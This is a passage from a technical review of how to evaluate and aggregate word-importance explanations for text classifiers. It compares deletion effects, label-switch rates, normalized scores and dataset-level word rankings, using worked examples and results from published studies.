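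| Ranking | e-SNLI, probability | e-SNLI, log-odds | Triage, probability | Triage, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.591 | 4.138 | 0.433 | 2.557 |
| LIME | 0.663 | 4.803 | **0.464** | 2.811 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.658 | 4.709 | 0.453 | **2.868** |
| S1-SHAP | **0.664** | **4.927** | 0.446 | 2.811 |
| Random | 0.195 | 1.496 | 0.056 | 0.354 |

Larger losses in score are better. Every method far outperforms random deletion whether the loss is measured in probability or log-odds, but the order of the better methods depends on the scale. On triage, LIME ranks first in probability and KernelSHAP ranks first in log-odds.

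Across four models, S1-SHAP did significantly better than KernelSHAP when the change in score was measured in log-odds (p = 0.004), but not when it was measured in probability (p = 0.606), so the conclusion depends on the scale. Delaunay treats the log-odds result as an advantage of S1-SHAP, but S1-SHAP fits its scores to log-odds, so a test in log-odds favors it for the same reason that a deletion test favors leave-one-out.

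The random ranking in this audit also suggests that masking words disturbed the model, which had not been trained with a mask. When Delaunay masked words instead of deleting them, the average loss from random words in e-SNLI rose from 0.195 to 0.297, while the loss from S1-SHAP's top-ranked words fell from 0.664 to 0.598. Masking random words thus produced about half the loss of masking the top-ranked ones, so 0.598 is a weaker result than it would seem without the random ranking.

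Another control keeps the text the same and changes the rest of the prompt. Listing the answer options in a different order switched 11.1% of Tev1-0.8B's labels, 2.9% for a 4-billion-parameter version of it, and none for one of the larger models. These switches don't affect a deletion test that keeps the order fixed. But Tev1-0.8B's labels change so easily that a 5% switch rate after a deletion would be weak evidence that the deleted words are important to the task.

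### Switches when models explain themselves

Generative models can also explain their answers in words, and some tests of these explanations count label switches. One such test, published in 2023, inserts a word into the text and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the inserted word.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, object that this counts a change in a class's probability from 49% to 51% as important but ignores a change from 1% to 49%. They replace the switch with the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities:

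$$\text{TVD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_k |P_k - Q_k|$$

In a two-class model, this measure is 0.02 for the first change and 0.48 for the second. They chose it over a logarithmic measure because it gives little weight to shifts between very small probabilities, which are unlikely to affect the label.

They also object that a model could pass the old test by repeating the whole input as its explanation, which would then mention every inserted word. They therefore calculate the correlation between the size of the probability shift and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. The table gives results for Llama-2-70B when it answers first and explains afterwards. ECQA contains multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and in ComVE the model has to pick which of two sentences defies common sense.

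| Dataset | Words that switched the answer but went unmentioned | Correlation between probability shift and mention |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA looks best on the old test and worst on the new one. The model's explanations on ECQA repeat much of the question, so they mention influential and unimportant words about equally often.

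This is a good reason to distrust the old test, but it doesn't isolate the advantage of measuring probabilities over counting switches. Siegel and colleagues made two changes together: they measured the size of each shift, and they included insertions that had little effect. The second change is the one that exposes explanations that mention everything, because it works like a control. An experimenter could make it while still counting switches, by comparing how often explanations mention words that switched the answer and words that didn't. The edits were also insertions of adjectives and adverbs, so the correlations can't be assumed to hold for deletion.

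### Models that return only labels or rounded confidences

Some commercial models return only text, not scores, so researchers have tried asking them to state their confidence. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, asked ChatGPT to label 100 sentences from film reviews and give a confidence between 0 and 1. The stated confidences were mostly round numbers such as 0.8 or 0.9.

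Deleting a single word left the model's stated confidence unchanged for 82.6% of words when the prompt asked for an explanation before the label, and for 54.5% when the label came first. The review "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever." had a stated confidence of 0.9, which did not change when "ever" was deleted. Deleting "greatest" as well lowered it to 0.8, and it was still 0.8 when only "One of the, movies." was left.

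One test correlates each word's attribution score with the effect of deleting that word. For leave-one-out, these are the same numbers, so the correlation should be 1. It was 0.00 with one prompt and −0.02 with the other because the researchers had to order so many tied words at random.

Label switches were also rare. Deleting the top-ranked word switched 7% to 18% of labels, depending on the prompt and the explanation method, compared with about 25% in earlier work on a fine-tuned RoBERTa. Huang and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT could often guess the missing word or treated the gap as a typo. If so, the label may have stayed the same even when the word mattered. The experiment is small and the model is three years old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. The problem of rounded scores remains wherever a model states its confidence in words.

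A stated confidence is also text that the model generates, and it can differ from the probability the model assigns to the label. Delaunay compared the two in Gemma4-8B. On sentence pairs designed to mislead, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.378 for stated probabilities and 0.144 for probabilities read from the first output token. On ordinary e-SNLI pairs, the gap was smaller for stated probabilities (0.045) than for first-token probabilities (0.286). Neither source was reliably better, although the tests of stated probabilities used half as many texts.

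Even a precise number labeled "confidence" may be the wrong score. In four of the five decision models, Delaunay found that it is calculated from how evenly the probability is spread over the $K$ classes:

$$c = 1 + \frac{1}{\ln K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

For probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, the formula gives a confidence of 0.632. It ignores which class has the highest probability. In a two-class model, a deletion that changes the probabilities from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6 switches the label but leaves this confidence unchanged. An experimenter should therefore record the class probabilities themselves.

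Later work offers three other ways to study such models, the first of which is to sample many outputs. In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) replace a token with a close neighbor and generate several responses to both the original and the edited prompt. They measure how similar the original responses are to one another and to the responses after the edit. If the second similarity is clearly lower, the token had an effect beyond the model's normal variation.

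Repeated runs can also turn labels into estimated probabilities. If a model answers "positive" in 95 of 100 runs on the full text and 85 of 100 after a deletion, the difference is larger than chance would usually produce. But testing each token of a 20-token text this way takes 2,100 runs, and the method fails if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Variation between runs is also a weak control, since in the patient descriptions most of the effects that exceeded it did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase.

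Where log-probabilities are available, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, propose the score

$$A_i = \ln \frac{P(\text{response} \mid \text{full prompt})}{P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt with token } i \text{ unknown})}$$

The denominator averages over the tokens that could have stood in position $i$, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. Like input marginalization, the score therefore measures what the token adds to its context, not the effect of deleting it. It works for responses of any length, but for a single label it shrinks at high probabilities, much as a probability difference does. If the label's probability falls from 0.989 to 0.943, the score is only 0.05, although the log-odds fall by 1.7.

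The third option is to ask the model for an edited text that would get a different label. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) tested this with three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The edits could be faithful and close to the original, but some did not switch the label. Each edit therefore had to be checked by running the model on the edited text, which requires only the label it returns.

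### Comparing scores across models

Full scores don't make two models comparable, because the arbitrary scale of the logits affects probabilities too. If a developer halves all the logits, a drop from 4 to 2 becomes a drop from 2 to 1, and the drop in probability rises from 0.10 to 0.15.

A further problem with scores based on cumulative deletion, such as comprehensiveness, is that the best score any ranking can reach depends on the model. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with two linear models, each of which sums four contributions and outputs 1.0 for the full text. Each model's explanation is perfectly accurate, and the score is the average drop in output after one, two, three and four deletions.

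| Contributions of the four features | Score of the perfect explanation | Lowest and highest possible scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | (0.4 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.75 | 0.50 and 0.75 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | (0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.90 | 0.35 and 0.90 |

The second model gets a higher score only because it relies mostly on one feature. Redundancy also lowers the highest possible score. In another of their examples, a model needs just one feature from each of two pairs, and no ranking can score above 0.6.

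The highest possible score varies widely between real classifiers. On the same short Yelp reviews, it averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDb and 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first model and poor for the second.

Their remedy rescales each score by its limits:

$$\text{normalized score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{lowest possible}}{\text{highest possible} - \text{lowest possible}}$$

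Both linear models then score 1. Finding the exact limits means trying every order of deletion, which is impractical for all but the shortest texts, so Edin and colleagues approximate them with beam search. The search took about a minute for a 100-token text and ten minutes for a 512-token text with BERT. Most datasets needed a beam of 5 candidates, but one needed 1,000.

In tests of twelve models and eight explanation methods, normalization mattered mainly for comparisons between models. It often changed which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but it mostly preserved the order of the explanation methods within a model. On AG-News, a dataset of news topics, the rank correlation between the original and normalized comprehensiveness scores was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for explanation methods.

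Edin and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that measures based on label switches have the same flaw, because a model that relies on fewer words needs fewer deletions to switch. For single-token deletion, the highest possible switch rate is the share of texts in which at least one deletion switches the label. The method in the earlier example found a switching token in 10 of 25 such texts, so it achieved 40% of the highest possible rate. The experimenter can scale deletion effects in the same way, using the largest and smallest effect in each text as the limits.

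Normalizing also removes information. A comparison of how much two classifiers depend on single words should use the original deletion effects or switch rates, with controls, because the difference in ceilings is part of what is being measured. A normalized score of 1 only means that no other ranking does better on the test. If deletion damages the text, the limits used for normalizing include the effects of that damage.

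### When to count switches

Label switches are the right measure when the question is whether a change in score alters a decision. If a bank approves every application with a probability above 0.5, an applicant whose probability falls from 0.95 to 0.80 still gets the loan, but one whose probability falls from 0.52 to 0.48 doesn't. The experimenter should use the bank's own threshold. If the bank uses the scores to set interest rates or to decide which applications to read first, a change in score can affect applicants without crossing a threshold, and a switch rate won't count it.

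The importance of a switch rate also depends on how many decisions a system makes. Yang and colleagues called the excess switch rate of 0.7 percentage points in the biographies practically negligible. At that rate, a system that makes a million decisions a year would have about 7,000 additional changed decisions. Measuring such a small rate reliably requires many texts, and a change in score may reveal the underlying tendency with fewer.

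Label switches also have two advantages over changes in score. At a threshold of 0.5, they stay the same when a developer rescales the logits. They also reveal when another label scores higher than the original one, which a change in the original label's score can't show by itself.

Finally, an experimenter can record switches without access to scores. An outside auditor can therefore test a commercial classifier that returns only "approved" or "refused", and can run control deletions in the same way. When scores are available, recording both switches and score changes takes no extra runs, because the labels follow from the scores and the threshold.

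## What goes wrong when importance is added up over tokens and texts?

A deletion test on one text shows which tokens the classifier needed for that text. People who build or audit a classifier usually want to know which words it relies on in general. They can't read thousands of explanations, so they combine the results for each word over a whole dataset. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) describes a classifier that detects spam in Amazon toy reviews. "Christmas" was one of the words that most encouraged a spam label, which a single review could not have shown.

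A ranking like this can mislead even when every deletion behind it is correct, because how the results are combined affects which words rank highest.

### Four summaries

Suppose that word $w$ occurs $n_w$ times in the dataset. Write $d_{w,j}$ for the effect of deleting its $j$-th occurrence and $F_{w,j}$ for the switch indicator. The usual summaries are

$$\text{sum} = \sum_{j} d_{w,j} \qquad\qquad \text{mean} = \frac{1}{n_w} \sum_{j} d_{w,j}$$

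$$\text{mean absolute value} = \frac{1}{n_w} \sum_{j} |d_{w,j}| \qquad\qquad \text{switch rate} = \frac{1}{n_w} \sum_{j} F_{w,j}$$

The switch rate here is the share of a word's occurrences whose deletion switches the label.

Before combining deletion effects, the experimenter has to measure them against the same class. The effect defined earlier uses the score of the predicted label, and that label differs between texts. If "dreadful" always adds 1.8 to the evidence for a negative label, deleting it has an effect of 1.8 in a review classified as negative and −1.8 in one classified as positive. With 20 reviews of each kind, the mean effect is zero, even though the classifier treats the word the same way in all of them. Mor and colleagues avoid this by calculating a separate ranking for each predicted class.

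The switch rate also depends on how texts of different lengths are weighted. Suppose 2 of 10 deletions switch the label of one text and none of 190 deletions switch the label of another. The overall rate is 1% if every deletion counts equally, but 10% if the experimenter calculates a rate for each text and then averages the two.

### Common words

A sum favors words that occur often. In this invented example, the effects ignore the direction of the change.

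| Word | Occurrences | Mean absolute effect | Sum of absolute effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 10,000 | 0.02 | 200 |
| dreadful | 40 | 1.8 | 72 |

The total importance of "the" is nearly three times that of "dreadful", although deleting "the" hardly changes any prediction. Mor and colleagues warn that enough noisy scores can give a function word a high total.

Much of the trouble comes from summing absolute values. If the effects of deleting "the" are noise, positive as often as negative, they mostly cancel when the experimenter keeps the signs. With normally distributed noise, the signed sum over 10,000 occurrences has a standard deviation of only about 2.5. If deleting "the" instead lowers the logit by 0.02 every time, the total of 200 is real, but the effect on any one text is still tiny.

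Mor and colleagues describe an earlier formula, from the developers of LIME, that takes the square root of the total. This reduces 200 and 72 to about 14.1 and 8.5, but it can't change how the words rank.

Dividing by the number of occurrences does change the order. Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2023), in *TopEx*, make this an explicit choice. Their score for a word is

$$g_w = C(w) \sum_{j} |v_{w,j}|$$

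where $v_{w,j}$ is the word's Shapley value at its $j$-th occurrence. With $C(w) = 1$ the score is a sum. With $C(w) = 1/n_w$ it is a mean absolute value, which Havaldar and colleagues use for their detailed results. In their illustration, "tasty" has values of 0.73 and 1.29 in two texts, so it scores 1.01.

Hou and Castanon (2023), in *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*, keep the sum but give more weight to words that are rare in a random collection of 50,000 Wikipedia articles. This greatly lowers the score of "the", which is common everywhere, but not of words that are frequent in film reviews and rare elsewhere. They also count how many top-ranked words appear in the lists for more than one class. Their explanation method produced far fewer of these than the methods they compared it with, which they take as a good sign because a word that marks a review as positive shouldn't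 also mark one as negative. But "not" can support either label, depending on what follows it, so a faithful ranking may well include it in both lists.

A simple check is to correlate the scores with word frequency. *Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2020) does this for the word importance that its own method learns and finds no significant correlation, which suggests that the method wasn't merely picking out common words.

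### Rare words

Means and switch rates have the opposite weakness. If a word occurs in only two texts and both deletions switch the label, its switch rate is 100%, and no other word can rank above it. The Wilson interval shows how little we know about such a word. It gives a range of plausible values for the true rate and works for small samples:

$$\frac{1}{1 + z^2/n} \left( \hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1 - \hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}} \right)$$

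Here $\hat{p}$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of texts, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For two switches in two texts, the interval runs from about 34% to 100%. For 60 switches in 80 texts, it runs from about 65% to 83%. Ranking words by the lower end of the interval sensibly puts the word with 60 switches first, because there is much more evidence that its rate is high.

Large vocabularies make the problem worse. Suppose 5,000 words occur in two texts each and every deletion has an independent 5% chance of switching the label. About 12 of these words will have a switch rate of 100% by chance, and they will rank at the top.

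Mor and colleagues had a similar problem when they ranked words by rate. For toy reviews with a non-spam label, the top words included "narrower", "tipping" and "mouths". Their software therefore ignores words that occur fewer than five times, which also saves time and, in their experiments, barely reduced quality.

A relative cutoff needs checking against the size of the dataset. Jalali, Zhou and Yu (2023), in *Multi-resolution Interpretation and Diagnostics Tool for Natural Language Classifiers*, drop words below 0.01% of the number of observations, which they think suits topics of different sizes. Two of their three topics had 10,000 Yelp reviews each. If each review counts as an observation, the cutoff for those topics is one review, so it removes no words. When they trained a separate model for each topic, the top words included the first names "tina" and "natalie", which they note were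 not frequent in the data.

A frequency cutoff can also remove rare words that the classifier depends on, such as the name of a drug in hospital notes. Reporting each word's rate with an interval instead keeps these words in the ranking and shows how uncertain their rates are.

### Words with effects in both directions

Suppose a word adds 1 to the logit in half of its texts and subtracts 1 in the other half. Its mean effect is zero, the same as for a word the classifier ignores. Its mean absolute effect is 1, which correctly shows that the word matters.

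But absolute values also turn noise into importance. If a word's effects are normally distributed noise around zero with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the mean absolute value is

$$\sigma \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8\,\sigma$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, the useless word scores about 0.40, so it ranks above a word that adds exactly 0.3 to the logit in every text. Adding more texts doesn't help, because the mean absolute value converges to about 0.40, not zero. It is therefore better to report both the mean and the mean absolute value, and to compare the mean absolute value with that of control deletions.

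When a word's mean importance is close to zero but its mean absolute importance is high, an experimenter can look at the contexts in which it appears. "Good" may support a positive label in most reviews but oppose it after "not". The experimenter can then summarize the occurrences that follow a negation separately from the rest.

Splitting can also reveal mistakes. Jalali and colleagues give a toy example of a review that begins "I have never had a bad meal", which a classifier wrongly labels as a complaint because it doesn't handle "never". In a ranking over all texts, "bad" would look like a reasonable complaint word. The mistake shows up only in the negated occurrences. Deleting "never" from such reviews is a useful test because it reverses their meaning. If the score hardly changes, the classifier is probably ignoring the negation.

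The topic of a text is another kind of context. Jalali and colleagues trained a neural network to recognize complaints in 15,000 restaurant, 10,000 hotel and 10,000 beauty reviews. They explained its predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network to the input words. They then combined the scores, both across all reviews and separately for each topic.

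"Tasteless" came second in the combined list for all reviews but was not among the top 40 words for hotels or for beauty. Of the top 40 complaint words for restaurants, 25 were missing from the other two lists, compared with 6 for beauty and 2 for hotels. The combined list represents restaurant reviews fairly well but hotel and beauty reviews poorly.

### Words that occur near the decision boundary

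A word's switch rate also depends on which texts it occurs in, because a smaller deletion effect is enough to switch the label when the margin is small. For example, "but" and "somewhat" probably occur more often in mixed reviews, where margins tend to be small. The table shows invented results for two words that each occur in 100 texts.

| Word | Switches, narrow margin | Switches, wide margin | Switches, all texts |
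|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 of 80 (30%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |
| B | 8 of 20 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |

Word A has the higher switch rate overall, but word B has the higher rate in both groups. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens because 80 of the 100 texts with word A have narrow margins, compared with 20 of those with word B.

Margin bands fix this in the same way as for datasets. If both bands get equal weight, the rates are 17.5% for word A and 25% for word B. Another option is a logistic regression with the margin as a covariate, meaning an extra variable that the model adjusts for:

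$$\ln \frac{P}{1 - P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 b + \beta_2 m$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the deletion switches the label, $b$ is 1 for word B and 0 for word A, and $m$ is the margin. When we fit the regression to the table, with $m$ equal to 1 for wide margins and 0 for narrow ones, the estimated odds of a switch are about 1.65 times as high for word B as for word A. Without the margin term, they are 0.57 times as high.

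The regression can also use the exact margin of each text, which avoids the need for enough texts in every band. But it then assumes that the log-odds of a switch fall linearly as the margin grows. If that is wrong, the estimates for the words will include some of the effect of the margin.

Neither method makes up for a lack of data. With equal weights, word B's rate is 7.5 percentage points higher, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −6 to 21 points. These counts show that we shouldn't trust the overall ranking, but they don't establish that word B has the higher rate. When logits are available, the experimenter can also compare the words' mean deletion effects within each band, which uses even the deletions that didn't switch the label.

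### Adding up pieces, words and topics

Ranking words requires one score per word, and researchers combine the scores of a split word's pieces in different ways. Havaldar and colleagues add them. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) averages them. Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions*, take the highest.

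The rule for combining the scores of a word's pieces can change how words rank. Suppose a word has three pieces with scores of 0.9, 0.1 and −0.4. The sum is 0.6, the mean is 0.2 and the maximum is 0.9. A one-token word with a score of 0.5 ranks above this word under the mean, but below it under the sum or the maximum. The mean is preferred in the paper on proxy models because it is meant to make a word's importance independent of how the tokenizer splits it. But if the tokenizer split off a fourth piece with a score of zero, the mean would fall to 0.15 and the sum would stay at 0.6. Since tokenizers split rare words more often than common ones, the rule also affects how high rare words rank.

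A deletion test doesn't need such a rule if the experimenter deletes all the pieces together. Adding is reasonable for Shapley values because a text's token values add up to the difference between the scores of the full text and the empty one, whereas the effects of single deletions don't add up to any particular quantity.

The same problem arises when the effects of different words are added to measure the importance of a group, such as adjectives. The sum can omit words that substitute for each other and count the joint effect of a phrase such as "not bad" twice. A sum of single-deletion effects therefore can't support a claim such as "adjectives provide 60% of the evidence".

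To measure a group's importance, the experimenter should delete all its members from each text at once. This takes only one extra run per text for each group, but it damages the text more than a single deletion. The control should therefore delete the same number of random tokens. If a word occurs more than once in a text, the experimenter should delete all its occurrences together.

Havaldar and colleagues add up words to compare two models, DistilRoBERTa and GPT-2. They assign each word to one or more topics and calculate

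$$G_t = \sum_{w} P(t \mid w)\, g_w$$

where $P(t \mid w)$ is the share of word $w$ that belongs to topic $t$. They then rescale the topic scores of each model to add up to one. When the models predicted five-star Yelp reviews, DistilRoBERTa's score for a dining topic was 0.012 higher than GPT-2's, and its score for a negativity topic was 0.012 lower. These differences are small, and the paper gives no intervals for them, so training the same models again might change them.

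When frequency weighting turns $g_w$ into a mean, a word that occurs twice contributes as much to its topic's score as a word that occurs 2,000 times. A topic with many rare words can therefore get a high score from them.

Havaldar and colleagues also describe a variant that adds up the signed values within each text before taking absolute values. If the food words in one review have Shapley values of 2 and −1.5, the variant counts the review as 0.5, while taking absolute values first gives 3.5. The variant measures the topic's net effect on each prediction, and the topic scores for a single text still add up to the model's output. This is no longer true for the whole dataset once the absolute values for different texts are added together.

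### Separating important words from background noise

Mor and colleagues tried to find a formula that favors neither common nor rare words. They start from an explanation method called Anchor, which keeps one token in place while a language model randomly replaces others. The token counts as an anchor if the label stays the same with a high enough probability. An anchor is therefore close to a sufficient token, whereas deletion tests whether a token is necessary.

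For each word $w$ and predicted class $c$, $A^+$ is the number of occurrences that are anchors, and $A^-$ is the number that are not. The rate is $A^+ / (A^+ + A^-)$. An experimenter could use the same formulas for deletions by letting $A^+$ count the deletions that switch the label. The rate would then be the switch rate per word.

Their own formula comes from a simple model of how noise gets into the counts, in which some anchors are genuine and others are errors of the method.

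1. Genuine anchors are words drawn from a distribution $q$, which is what the researchers want to know. All other words, including false anchors, come from a background distribution $p$.
2. If a share $\alpha$ of the anchors is genuine, the word makes up a share $\alpha q + (1 - \alpha) p$ of all anchors.
3. The word's share of the non-anchors provides an estimate of $p$.
4. Solving for $q$ gives

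$$\tilde{q}(w, c) = \frac{1}{\alpha} \cdot \frac{A^+(w,c)}{\sum_{w'} A^+(w',c)} - \left( \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1 \right) \frac{A^-(w,c)}{\sum_{w'} A^-(w',c)}$$

Mor and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so the score is twice the word's share of the anchors minus its share of the non-anchors. They then smooth the scores to remove negative values, which doesn't change their order. The table applies the formula to an invented class with 1,000 anchors and 100,000 other occurrences.

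| Word | Anchors | Non-anchors | Square root of the anchor count | Rate | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 50 | 9,950 | 7.1 | 0.5% | 0.0005 |
| dreadful | 30 | 10 | 5.5 | 75% | 0.0599 |
| a word that occurs once | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.0020 |

The square root ranks "the" first, the rate ranks the word that occurs once first, and the new score ranks "dreadful" first. Under the new score, "the" gets almost no credit because it is even more common among the non-anchors. The word that occurs once scores low because it is only one of 1,000 anchors.

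They tested these formulas on logistic regression, BERT and its later relative DeBERTa. The models classified the sentiment of tweets about the coronavirus and about the film *The Social Dilemma*, and detected spam among Amazon reviews of toys and kitchen goods. They used only texts of up to 200 characters, since a single token has less influence in a longer text. For each class, they took the 20 top-ranked words, deleted them one after another from every text that contained them, and averaged the resulting drop in probability.

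The new score did well throughout, but the square root did about as well. The rate did worst, partly because the test favors common words. The test averages over all the texts in the class, including those that contain none of the 20 words, so a word that occurs in one text in 1,000 can hardly affect the average, however much that text's classification depends on it.

Mor and colleagues accept that the test doesn't separate the two best formulas, and they use the word lists to argue for their own. For positive tweets about the coronavirus, the square root ranked "co" and "corona" among the top 20 words, while their new score ranked both around 750th. On toy reviews with a non-spam label, though, the new score still had the common words "it" and "would" in its top ten.

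A further experiment provides better evidence because it doesn't reuse the texts' own words. Mor and colleagues wrote short sentences around top-ranked words and added each sentence to every text with the opposite label. Adding "It is just a small item." to toy reviews lowered the classifier's accuracy by 60%, compared with 8% when "usual" replaced "small". For "People should support others more." the drop was 62%, compared with 1% when "back" replaced "support". The versions with the replaced word serve as controls. But the sentences were written by hand and only eight are presented, so the results don't show how much a typical top-ranked word would lower accuracy.

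Applying the formula to deletions would not solve the margin problem. Deleting a word that mostly occurs in texts near the decision boundary would switch the label more often, and the formula would count every switch toward the word's importance. An experimenter could calculate the score separately in each margin band.

### Combining results within dialogue acts

In *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (August 2025), Yuan, Li and colleagues found that importance rankings from similar contexts were more relevant to individual predictions than one ranking for the whole dataset. Their classifier decides whether a customer in a service chat is a person or a language model. They group the text by dialogue act, meaning what a speaker is doing with a phrase, such as stating which area a hotel should be in.

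In advance, the method combines attribution scores for words and phrases within each dialogue act and stores the top-ranked ones for each class. For each new message, it then identifies the dialogue acts and adds up their stored scores.

They compared rankings by dialogue act with a single ranking on two sets of dialogues, one about hotels and one about travel. They combined scores with two formulas, including Mor and colleagues'. Deleting up to 20 top-ranked items reduced the probability significantly more with the rankings by dialogue act than with the single ranking, for both datasets, classes and formulas ($p < 0.05$ in every case). The scores came from an extension of Shapley values to groups of words, so the finding may not hold for single-deletion effects.

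The result doesn't show that the single ranking was wrong about the classifier, because deleting a word changes nothing in a message that doesn't contain it, and a list chosen to suit the message will usually share more words with it. Yuan and colleagues similarly attribute the smaller losses for messages with a human label to people's more varied wording, which means that fewer of the top 20 items appear in any one message. A ranking by context is better for explaining an individual prediction, while a ranking over the whole dataset still shows which words matter most overall.

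Rare words also become a problem again in smaller groups. A word that occurs 100 times in the dataset may occur only five times within one dialogue act, so each group needs its own minimum count and intervals.

### Checking a ranking on new texts

Some words rank high partly by luck, so their scores tend to fall on new texts. In the example with 5,000 rare words, the 12 or so words with a switch rate of 100% would have a rate of about 5% on new texts. Experimenters can correct for this by picking the words on one set of texts and estimating their effects on another. Both sets should be separate from the classifier's training data, because a classifier is usually more confident on its training texts, and wider margins lower the switch rate.

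Texts by the same author or about the same patient often repeat the same phrases, so they should all go into the same training, validation or test set. Morales-Sánchez, Montalvo and Martínez (2026) divide their data this way in *Reliable Automated Triage in Spanish Clinical Notes*. Their hospital records contain about 4.7 notes per patient, and they keep all of a patient's notes in one set.

Rönnqvist and colleagues sort web pages into eight types, such as how-to pages, discussions and song lyrics. They go further and repeat the whole procedure 100 times. Each time, they follow these steps:

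1. Randomly assign about two thirds of 38,760 documents to training and the rest to validation.
2. Train a new classifier.
3. Calculate attribution scores for the validation documents that it classifies correctly.
4. Select the 20 highest-scoring words in each document.

They keep a word only if it is selected in more than 60% of the repetitions and occurs in more than five documents. For discussions, "question", "forum" and "answer" passed easily. No word passed for spoken texts, a small class that the classifiers often got wrong. This result is useful because a single run would still have produced a list of words for that class.

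Each repetition trains a new classifier, so the surviving words show what classifiers tend to learn from these data. If one classifier depends on an odd word that the others ignore, this procedure discards the word as unstable. An auditor of that classifier should instead keep the model fixed and draw new samples of texts. Using only correctly classified documents also leaves out the words that lead to the classifier's mistakes, although Rönnqvist and colleagues note that the method could study wrong predictions too.

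Adding up scores over more texts does not correct errors in the scores themselves. The approach in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova, 2022) can combine scores from any method that gives each token a weight, provided the method reliably identifies important tokens. If deleting a word switches labels only because the deletion breaks the grammar, it will do the same in new texts, and the word will keep its high rank.
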